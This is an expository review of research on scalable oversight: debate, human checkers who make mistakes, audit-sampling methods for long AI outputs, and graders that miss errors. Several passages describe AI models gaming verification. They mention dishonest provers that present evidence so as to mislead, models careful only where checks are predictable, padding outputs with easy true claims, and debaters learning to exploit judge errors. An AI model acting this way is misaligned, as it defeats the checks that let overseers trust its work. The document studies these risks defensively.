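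Verified quotations do the same job in debates about texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a text that the judge couldn't read, and quoted passages as evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, with software checking that the quotations were genuine. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single model or person argues for one answer. Zhang and colleagues report that judges in these experiments were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

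A second model, acting as an opponent, can quote what a consultant model leaves out. If the consultant cites only the fall in injuries on Mill Road, for example, the opponent can quote the total for all ten roads. Menick and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues both proposed this kind of second model.

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the whole text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding evidence and not from better checking. They tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles where the judge could see the whole task. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. On a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, debate beat consultancy by 7 to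 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked what the critic said. In one of the other two, the judge verified the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. The theory of debate assumes that the judge checks the disputed step, so a judge that repeats the critic's opinion loses the protection debate is meant to provide. A single criticism worked as well as a full debate with replies. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't separate the effects of the critic's advantage and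 the judge's checking from general differences in ability.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides, and the judges answered before and after the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in a consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of its gain brought it up to chance. The debaters had no source text to quote from, which may partly explain the modest final accuracy. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but this level of confidence occurred in only 27.6% of cases.

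Language models did less well as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Weak judges may do better when the models they judge cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges.

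Most of these experiments measured how well judges decide, not how training on their verdicts changes the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models in debates where one writes a solution, another criticizes it and the first replies. According to Carro and colleagues, it provides the first evidence that training with debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in the reward than standard training with an AI judge does. They also cite another 2026 experiment, in which training with a weaker model as the judge improved mathematical accuracy but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

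## When the checker is a person who makes mistakes

The guarantees for spot checks and debates mostly assume that the checker makes no mistakes. People sometimes misread a time, skip a line or lose their place, which can lead them to accept a false claim or reject a true one. Zhang and colleagues work out what a review can still guarantee when a person does the checking.

In their example of a conference schedule with J requirements, an organizer draws one requirement at random in each round, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel don't overlap. The organizer asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Three numbers describe a round:

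- The *false-pass bound*, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the organizer carries it out correctly.
- The *execution bound*, c, is the lowest chance that the organizer carries out the check correctly.
- The *response bound*, a, is the lowest chance that an honest model supplies what the check needs.

We can calculate q from the structure of the task. A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one of its J requirements, so a requirement drawn at random is broken with probability at least 1/J, which gives q = 1 − 1/J. The other two numbers depend on the person and the model, and are inputs to the theory.

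A false claim fails a round whenever the organizer does the check correctly and the check exposes the error. The chance that it passes is therefore at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This formula allows for the worst case, in which every mistake lets a false claim through. If q is 50% and c is 90%, a false claim passes with probability at most 55%.

### The acceptance rule

The organizer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and a single failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organizer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20. Because people get tired, the review also has a *round budget* of T rounds, including any used for clarifying questions. If the score is still below the threshold after T rounds, the organizer rejects the claim, but this doesn't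 mean that the claim is false.

The first theorem covers false claims. Whatever the model does,

P(the score ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

The second covers true claims defended by an honest model. If K passes are enough to reach the threshold, and K is within the budget, then

P(the organizer accepts) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

The first theorem follows from the fact that a gambler who starts with £1 in a game that is fair at best has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching £20. Suppose the score is the gambler's money. In each round the gambler stakes all of it on the check passing, and a pass pays 1/q̄ pounds for every pound staked. If the claim is false, a pass has probability at most q̄, so on average the gambler has no more money after a round than before it. Suppose the gambler leaves on reaching £20. If the chance of this were more than one in twenty, the gambler would leave with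 more than £1 on average, which is impossible in such a game.

No stopping rule can make such a game profitable, so the organizer may look at the score after every round and accept as soon as it crosses the threshold. An ordinary statistical test with a fixed sample size loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look favorable. The model may also adapt its answers to everything the organizer has asked. The rounds don't have to be independent, but q̄ must be an upper bound on the chance of a pass in the next round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

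That condition is why the organizer draws from the full list every time. If the organizer crossed off each requirement after checking it, and misread the conflicting pair early on, no later check could find the conflict. Follow-up questions cause a similar problem, because the model's answers could lead the organizer away from the conflict. Zhang and colleagues solve this by reserving a fixed share of rounds, chosen by chance, for random draws. The model receives only the question, which doesn't show whether the round is a random draw or a follow-up. Each pass is then weaker evidence, so more passes are needed. For a schedule with 100 requirements and an organizer who is right 90% of the time, reaching a threshold of 20 takes 332 passes if every round is a random draw, and 1,663 if only one round in five is.

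The execution bound must also hold after every history, which is harder to justify. An organizer who thinks 12:15 am is just after noon will make the same mistake whenever that time comes up, so repeating the check doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence for the bound. A dishonest model could also give accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely.

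### How long a review should be

Suppose a schedule has ten requirements and one conflict. Even an organizer who never makes a mistake needs 29 random checks to keep the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, as with any argument where 10% of the steps are wrong. Going through the whole list would take only ten. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, 29 passed checks are still enough. But a true claim then passes all 29 only about 75% of the time, even if the model always answers adequately, because the organizer may wrongly reject it at any check.

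Checking each of the ten requirements once would be better on both counts. The false schedule would pass only if the organizer made a mistake on the conflict itself, which has a 1% chance, and a true one would pass about 90% of the time.

Random checks work much better if each one exposes a false claim at least half the time, as Freivalds' test does for a table of bills. With the same 99% reliability, a person who runs five checks accepts a false claim at most about 3% of the time and a true claim about 95% of the time.

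| Passes required | False claim accepted at most: one of ten requirements per check | False claim accepted at most: check that finds an error half the time | True claim accepted at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 29 | 4.9% | less than one in 100 million | 75% |

Each extra round lowers both the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of accepting a true one. A review must therefore be long enough to meet the target for false claims but short enough to meet the target for true ones. Zhang and colleagues call a review *certified* if the bounds guarantee both targets. With targets of at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance, reviews of five to ten rounds are certified for the halving check. No review is certified for the ten-requirement schedule, because soundness requires at least 29 rounds and completeness allows at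 most ten.

Fatigue further limits the number of rounds. In one of the paper's examples, the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and drops by a tenth of a percentage point each round. The check misses a false claim 20% of the time, and the targets are at most 10% false acceptance and at least 80% true acceptance. With these numbers, the certified reviews run from two to eleven rounds.

If no length works, the organizer needs a better check, since extra rounds won't help. For instance, a page listing each speaker's sessions in time order lets the organizer look for all of a speaker's clashes at once.

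### Several small checks or one large one

A single complete check that catches every error when done correctly has q = 0, but a person can still accept a false claim by making a mistake during the check. Someone who does the check correctly 94% of the time may accept a false claim 6% of the time. Several smaller checks can lower the total chance of accepting a false claim, even if each one is weaker, because the claim must pass all of them.

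But a true claim also has to pass every check, and the person has less effort to spend on each. Zhang and colleagues model the trade-off with

c = f × e^(−ℓ/r)

Here f rises with effort and expertise, r rises with expertise, and ℓ is the *cognitive load*, or how much the person has to read and keep in mind. Splitting a review helps only if it reduces the load enough to make up for its drawbacks.

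Their example compares two ways to check the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, which are multiplying the matrices directly and running five rounds of Freivalds' test. Both checks are allowed the same total effort and use the same calculating tool. The targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

| Review | False claim accepted at most | True claim accepted at least |
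|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One direct multiplication, with half the assumed load | 3.4% | 96.6% |

The five small checks meet both targets, but the direct multiplication misses one. If its load were half what Zhang and colleagues assumed, the direct multiplication would also meet both and would accept more true claims. They chose the loads for illustration, so the example shows that splitting can help, but not that it would help a real reviewer.

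Their proposition gives the reliability that is enough for each of n equal checks. If γ is the tolerated chance of rejecting a true claim, c must be at least the larger of

(1 − δ^(1/n)) / (1 − q) and (1 − γ)^(1/n) / a

The first expression is for rejecting false claims, and the second is for accepting true ones. For the five rounds, where a is 99%, they come to about 90% and 98.9%. Each small check therefore has to be more reliable than the single large one, which needs 95%. An expert who can do the large check with 95% reliability doesn't need to split it. The proposition compares only what the bounds guarantee, so a review that fails the test may still have low error rates in practice.

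### Models in place of people

Zhang and colleagues tested some of these ideas in simulations where a second language model played the human. They used *prover-verifier deliberation*, which the same three researchers describe in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges its weakest subclaim, for up to twelve rounds. An answer counts as accepted here only if the prover never changed it.

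The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
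| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. For the Claude pair, it is about 4.5 on GPQA Diamond but 0.8 on the harder exam, where an acceptance was, if anything, evidence that the answer was wrong. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged the claims it partly recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. A human rater who knows too little about the subject could make the same mistake.

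In the two stress tests mentioned earlier, Sonnet had to defend wrong answers to the GPQA Diamond questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes. One likely reason is that honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where the verifier is weak too, while the deliberate ones covered the whole set. The acceptance rate for deliberately wrong answers can therefore be low overall but higher on the hard questions, where checking matters most.

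The results also varied from run to run. Sedoc and colleagues report that Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's answers in one run, and 84.2% of those were right. In another run it accepted 54.5%, and 93.5% of those were right. They also got good results from a simpler method, in which they asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only unanimous answers. Sonnet answered 72% of the questions this way and got 91.5% of those right, though this took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

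None of these figures estimates q or c. The verifier in the simulations had no prescribed checks or score to keep, and it decided when an argument was good enough. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can reliably carry out the proposed checks.

### People judging one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organization Ought came closer to measuring human reliability with an experiment on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw a step without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely the step was to be right. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed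 only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Judges who saw the steps accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones under the most favourable rule for combining their estimates, but the researchers chose that rule after seeing the data. Under another rule, these judges accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones. Judges often gave very different estimates for the same step.

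These arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If the steps passed or failed independently, a survival rate of one half would mean that each step of a true argument passed about 85% of the time. At that rate, a true claim would survive five rounds only 44% of the time, compared with 95% if each step passed 99% of the time. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims, so the 85% reflects the response bound as well as the execution bound.

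The false claims got through mainly because judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation can show that something is missing. Ought suggested letting the second expert explain the flaw in their own words, but didn't test this.

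Judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Adding more judges can average out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a tendency they share.

### Whether people check at all

People may also skip a check they could have done. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI's advice only as far as it helps them verify that advice. They compare useful explanations with certificates for problems in NP. For example, a person can check a path drawn through a maze by following it to the exit. A list of the factors that most influenced a prediction usually doesn't help a person verify the prediction, even if it describes the model's reasoning faithfully.

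The same kind of explanation can be enough to verify the answer to one question but not another. If a model says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the highlight is enough to confirm the answer. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights three sentences of praise, the rest of the review may still be damning. Similarly, a valid path through a maze shows that there is a way out, but not that it leads to the nearest exit.

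Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether a person advised by an AI did better as a team than either did alone. In all five cases where they judged that the AI's explanation let the person verify its advice, the team did better. In the other 24, the team either did no better, or did better but might have done as well without the explanation. The split is strikingly clean, but Fok and Weld sorted the cases themselves when the results were already known.

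If people can verify a model's answers, even an inaccurate model is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. If its explanations let people recognize every correct answer, someone who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate reaches 55%.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested how the effort needed to check an AI's answer affects people's reliance on it. In five experiments with 731 participants in total, people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept.

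Showing the path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which take much longer to solve, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The reduction was bigger when the path was easier to check, for example when the AI highlighted it on the maze instead of listing directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

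Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice: people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If so, pay and the layout of the evidence can raise or lower a rater's execution bound. Making people work harder is a less certain remedy for overreliance. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, measures such as a forced wait before the explanation made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones.

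The maze experiments did not include a dishonest prover. The AI's errors always appeared as a path through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully would find them. The results show when people bother to check, but not how reliably they check when a prover has chosen the evidence to mislead them.

Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the possible causes of error. Three groups would get the same claims, records, tools and total time. The first would check each claim as a whole, the second would do small checks with all the evidence laid out, and the third would do the same small checks but ask a model for the evidence. Comparing the first two groups would show whether splitting the work helps, and comparing the last two would show whether the dialogue adds anything. If longer reviews rejected more true claims, records of each check would show whether the model had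 failed to supply usable evidence or the person had misjudged it.

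## Audit sampling: judging a long output from a few checked claims

A long output can contain more claims than a person has time to check. Suppose a model writes a report on flood defences for a town council, with 400 claims, each citing a source. The graduate students in Hirsch and colleagues' study took about ten minutes to check one sentence. At that rate, checking the whole report would take about 67 hours. A certificate that all 400 claims are right would have to cover every one, but a rater can establish a weaker conclusion, such as that fewer than 5% are wrong, with far fewer checks. Financial auditors draw this kind of conclusion about company accounts, and their standards set out how.

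### The auditor's terms

The international rules for audit sampling are in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530. The British and Irish audit regulators, the FRC and IAASA, use the same definitions in their national versions, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) and *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The American counterpart is *AS 2315*, published by the PCAOB, which oversees audits of listed companies.

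An auditor first defines the *population*, which is everything the conclusion will cover, such as all of a company's sales in a year. For the flood report, the population is the 400 cited claims. The auditor also decides what counts as an error. For example, if a customer's payment was still on its way when the auditor asked about the debt, the company's record of the debt isn't wrong. The rater of the flood report needs a similar rule for cases such as a correct figure with the wrong page number.

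The choice of population limits what a sample can reveal. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find missing sales by sampling the recorded ones, but could sample shipping documents and look for each shipment in the books. Similarly, no sample of the flood report's claims can show that the model left out an important study. To look for omissions, the rater would have to sample studies from another source, such as a database, and check whether the report covers them. Omissions can be the larger problem, as Agnoli and colleagues found with Google's health summaries.

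The *tolerable error rate* is the highest share of wrong items that the auditor will accept in the population. The PCAOB discusses it for tests of a *control*, a procedure a company uses to prevent mistakes, such as requiring a manager to approve each payment. An auditor who relies heavily on the sample might tolerate failures in 5% of cases or fewer, and one with other evidence might tolerate 10% or more. These tests use *attribute sampling*, in which every item either passes or fails.

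*Sampling risk* is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than checking every item would. The auditor may accept a population with too many errors, or reject one that is good enough. Limiting wrong acceptances is a form of soundness, and limiting wrong rejections is a form of completeness. Auditors worry more about wrong acceptance, because a wrong rejection usually leads to extra work that reveals the mistake.

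*Non-sampling risk* covers every other way to reach a wrong conclusion. The auditor may choose a check that can't find the error, or see an error without recognizing it. Checking all 400 claims would remove the sampling risk but not this one.

The sample also has to be representative, so every item needs a chance of selection. Random selection achieves this and lets the auditor calculate the sampling risk. Some auditors pick items by eye while trying to avoid a pattern, which the standards call *haphazard selection*. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which examined seven large firms, warns that haphazard selection carries a greater risk of bias. It also found teams that had recorded their selection as random when it was haphazard. A rater who picks claims by eye may favour those with short sources or familiar subjects.

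Predictable samples are worse still. If a rater always checks the first page, a model can learn to be careful only there, so a clean first page is no evidence that the other pages are accurate. The rater should draw the sample at random after the model has finished the report.

### A clean sample of 55 claims

A rate of 5% means 20 of the 400 claims are wrong. If the rater could draw the same claim more than once, each draw would have a 95% chance of landing on a correct claim, and the miss-probability formula for spot checks gives 59 draws. All 59 would land on correct claims only 4.8% of the time.

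In practice the rater won't check the same claim twice, so slightly fewer checks are enough. The chance that 55 checks all miss is

(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (326/346) = 4.8%

If all 55 claims are right, the rater can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 20 of the 400 are wrong. Checking 55 claims takes about nine hours, while checking all 400 would take 67. A report with 4,000 claims would need 58 checks, only three more. The PCAOB says that the number of items has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the population is very small.

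If the sample contains errors, the auditor *projects* them onto the population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The same method works for the flood report:

| Wrong claims among the 55 | Projected total in the report | Chance of finding so few if 20 are wrong |
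|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 1 | about 7 | 21% |
| 2 | about 15 | 46% |

The projection is the best estimate, but the auditor also has to allow for chance in the sampling. Two wrong claims in the sample give an estimated error rate of 3.6%, which is below the limit. But if the report had 20 wrong claims, a sample would still contain two or fewer of them nearly half the time. The PCAOB similarly says that with a sample of 60 and a tolerable rate of 5%, finding no failures may be good enough, but finding two or more may leave too much risk.

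Correcting the two wrong claims isn't enough, because the projection implies about a dozen more errors among the claims nobody has checked. ISA 530 requires auditors to investigate the cause of each error. If both wrong claims come from the same database, the rater can check every other claim from it. An auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has shown that it doesn't affect the other items. If the auditor can't check a selected item, perhaps because the documents are lost, it counts as an error. So the rater should count a claim with a dead link as wrong unless there is another way to check it, and shouldn't replace it with an easier claim.

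Accepting a report only if the sample contains no errors means rejecting many good reports. A report with four wrong claims, or 1%, would pass only 55% of the time. If the rater plans from the start to check 85 claims and allow one error, the risk of accepting a report with 20 wrong claims stays just under 5%, and the report with four passes 80% of the time. Two of the firms that the FRC reviewed offer a similar choice in tests of controls, either testing 25 items and allowing no failures or testing 40 and allowing one.

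In audit sampling, 95% confidence describes how often the test would detect a bad population. The FRC writes that auditors take it to mean a 95% probability that the accounts are free of serious error, but that probability also depends on what the auditor believed before sampling. Suppose a rater thought the flood report had only a 20% chance of being acceptable. Even if every acceptable report passed, a clean sample of 55 would raise that chance to 84%, not 95%.

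Other checks can reduce the sample needed. The PCAOB's standard includes a model that multiplies the risks of each check missing a serious misstatement. If a company's controls would miss it half the time, and the auditor's other procedures would miss it 30% of the time, the sample can miss it 33% of the time and the overall risk is still 5%. With a tolerable rate of 5%, this would cut the 59 draws to 22. For the flood report, the other check might be a program that compares quotations with their sources. But the multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently, and auditors can overestimate how much the other checks catch. In several audits, the FRC found that teams had tested too few items because they overestimated the assurance from other procedures.

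### Weighting claims by importance

Attribute sampling treats every claim alike, but the expected height of a flood matters more to the council than the year the river wall was built. For auditors, money is a natural measure of importance.

*Stratification* means dividing the population into groups of similar items and sampling each group separately. The FRC's standard gives the example of a balance in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. The auditor can concentrate on those items, but must not apply the results to the other 80%. Drawing a separate conclusion about each group takes more work than drawing one about the whole population. If 100 of the flood report's claims are statistics, the rater needs 45 clean checks to conclude that fewer than 5% of them are wrong, and 54 more to conclude the same about the other 300 claims.

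In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor draws individual pounds instead of invoices and examines the invoice that contains each pound. An invoice for £10,000 is therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as one for £100. The conclusion is about the share of the money that is wrong, not the share of the invoices. The FRC entered the same case into the sample-size calculators of all seven firms, with a balance of £31.5 million and a limit of £1.2 million on errors. The calculators gave sample sizes from 71 to 79 items. The clean-sample formula gives 78 for 95% confidence, since £1.2 million is 3.8% of the balance.

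A rater can do the same with points for importance. Suppose the council's decision rests on 20 key claims, which get 20 points each. The 110 supporting claims get three points each, and the 270 background claims get one each, for a total of 1,000 points. The rater draws 59 points at random and checks the claims they belong to.

| Group | Claims | Share of points | Average number checked in an equal-chance sample of 55 | Average number checked with 59 points |
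|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 20 | 40% | 3 | 14 |
| Supporting | 110 | 33% | 15 | 18 |
| Background | 270 | 27% | 37 | 15 |

A claim can carry several points, so the 59 draws cover only about 47 different claims. If all of these are right, the rater can be 95% confident that the wrong claims carry less than 5% of the points. The chance of catching a particular wrong claim rises from 14% to 70% if it is a key claim and falls from 14% to 6% if it is a background claim.

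The sample still misses the wrong key claim 30% of the time, and one such claim may be enough to ruin the decision. A single false claim can overturn an entire argument, whereas an error in a sale recorded at £500 can overstate a company's income by at most £500. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk. Under this rule, the rater would check all 20 key claims and sample 55 of the other 380, for a total of 75 checks.

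In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) makes a related argument about software that reads invoices and bank statements. An error rate averaged over all characters gives a wrong letter in a paragraph of text about as much weight as a missing minus sign. Lonkar therefore proposes separate limits on errors in critical fields, so that good results elsewhere can't offset those errors. The proposal is theoretical and has not been supported by experiments.

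The rater also has to judge how important each claim is, because a claim doesn't state its own value as an invoice does. The rater can work backwards from the report's recommendation and ask which claims would change it if they were false. A claim that looks like background may turn out to matter, so the points assigned for importance are a source of non-sampling risk too.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

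A rater who planned 55 checks and finds an error can't keep checking until the numbers look better. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes audits that can stop at any time without losing their guarantee. These audits rely on the same fact about gamblers as Zhang and colleagues' acceptance rule.

In a simple version, the rater bets against the hypothesis that 5% of the claims are wrong. The score starts at 1. If the rater expects the true rate to be about 1%, a suitable bet multiplies the score by 99/95 for each right claim and divides it by 5 for each wrong one. If 5% of the claims are wrong, the average effect of a check is

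0.95 × 99/95 + 0.05 × 1/5 = 1

so the score doesn't grow on average. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and the rater can accept the report as soon as it does.

| Wrong claims found so far | Right claims needed to reach a score of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73 |
| 1 | 112 |
| 2 | 151 |

These numbers assume that a claim can be drawn more than once. A rater who staked the whole score on every check would need only 59 correct claims, but a single wrong one would reduce the score to zero. The more cautious bet requires 14 more checks when there are no errors, but it lets the review continue after a few wrong claims.

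Shekhar and colleagues run a game like this against every possible value of the misstated share of the company's money. They rule out a value when the score against it reaches the threshold, and the remaining values form a range that shrinks as the audit goes on. They call an audit *risk-limiting* if it ends with a range no wider than ε that contains the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. The term comes from election audits, which test an announced result and give every vote the same weight.

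Random selection saves a lot of work. To be completely certain, an auditor would have to check the largest items first and continue until the rest made up less than ε of the total. With ε at 5%, that would mean checking about 350 of the flood report's 400 claims.

The auditor can also use predictions from an AI system without knowing how accurate they are for this company. The method draws suspicious transactions more often and gives errors in them less weight to compensate. If a transaction is twice as likely to be drawn as it would be based on its value alone, an error in it counts half as much. Shekhar and colleagues also describe a way to use the predictions that phases them out if they turn out to be unrelated to the errors. For the flood report, a second model could mark doubtful claims, and the rater could check those more often without trusting the marks.

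### Longer outputs and padding

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, study a rater whose budget stays the same while outputs get longer. In their model, a good output has no false claims and a bad one has a fixed number. The rater checks a few claims at random and passes the output if they are all true. The *predictive value of a pass* is the probability that an output which passed is good:

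p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

where p is the probability that an output is good before any check, and q is the share of bad outputs that pass.

Suppose the rater checks five claims at random, and a bad output has two false ones. If the output has ten claims, the rater misses both false ones with probability 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. If it has 80, the probability is 75/80 × 74/79, or 88%. The table assumes that half of all outputs are good.

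| | 10 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs that pass five checks | 22% | 88% |
| Predictive value of a pass | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Checks needed for a value of 0.8 | 5 | 40 |
| Checks needed for a value of 0.9 | 7 | 53 |

The share of all outputs that pass rises from 61% to 94%, so someone who watched only the pass rate would think quality had improved. But for the longer outputs, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14, so it should hardly change what the rater believes.

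Bańka and Chudziak turn this into a decision rule. If the harm of accepting a bad output is four times the benefit of accepting a good one, the rater should accept only when the predictive value is at least 0.8. Five clean checks meet this threshold for the output with ten claims, but not for the one with 80.

Auditors find that population size hardly affects how many checks they need, but here the number grows roughly in proportion to it. This is because auditors judge by the rate of false claims, while here a fixed number of them makes an output bad, however long it is. Two false claims in 80 are only 2.5%, which an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5% would accept. When Bańka and Chudziak let the false claims grow with the output, at 20% of the total, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76.

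A model can meet a tolerable error rate by *padding* its output with easy true claims. An output with two false claims out of ten has an error rate of 20%. Adding 70 true claims lowers the rate to 2.5%, but both false claims remain. Financial auditors have some protection against this because they set their limit for misstatements as an amount of money, and adding correct sales doesn't reduce the amount misstated. A rater can likewise set a fixed limit on the number of false claims, or on their total importance points, regardless of the output's length. The number of checks then has to grow with the output. Bańka and Chudziak suggest either accepting this or limiting output length.

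Their experiments confirm the formulas but reveal little about real outputs. They assembled each output from benchmark claims with known labels, and their simulated checker was always right, so the results could hardly have differed from the theory. The assumption that half of all outputs are good also matters. If 90% were good, passing five checks would raise the probability that an output with 80 claims is good from 90% to only 91%.

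### Graders that miss errors

The figure of 59 assumes that the rater recognizes every error. If the rater catches only a share Se of them, called the *sensitivity*, each check finds an error less often, and the required number of clean checks becomes

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.05 × Se)

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, made this calculation for transcripts, the records of what AI agents did during a test. They were looking for flaws in the tests themselves. In one case, an agent was supposed to run three programs and read two labels from the resulting graph, but it could find the labels in the code without running anything. They estimated that people who catch 80% of the flaws would need to check about 75 transcripts, and find no instance of a given flaw, to show that fewer than 5% of transcripts have it.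 Automated scanners that catch half would need about 120.

The scanners, which were language models with written instructions, varied far more than that when Mohl and colleagues compared them with human graders. The last column below shows the formula applied to some of their results.

| Scanner and flaw | Measured sensitivity | Clean transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing | 93% | 63 |
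| GPT-5.4, answers that the agent can see | 70% | 85 |
| GPT-5.4, unclear answer formats | 25% | 239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, broken tools | 17% | 351 |

The measurements are rough. The confidence interval for the last scanner's sensitivity runs from 0% to 46%, and if the sensitivity is zero, no sample would be large enough. A useful estimate needs about 100 confirmed flaws, which the researchers struggled to find. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, finding 100 would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts. The human graders may also have missed some flaws.

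The formula also assumes that someone confirms every reported flaw, so there are no false alarms. It further assumes that misses are independent, which is false if a rater keeps making the same mistake. Measured sensitivity is an average, so it can also be too optimistic when a prover chooses the errors.

### Using the model's confidence

A model's stated confidence can help estimate its accuracy from a limited number of human checks. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) group a model's answers by stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's result by the group's size. The estimate of overall accuracy is valid even if the model is badly overconfident, because they use its confidence only to group the answers. The grouping improves the estimate if the groups differ in accuracy.

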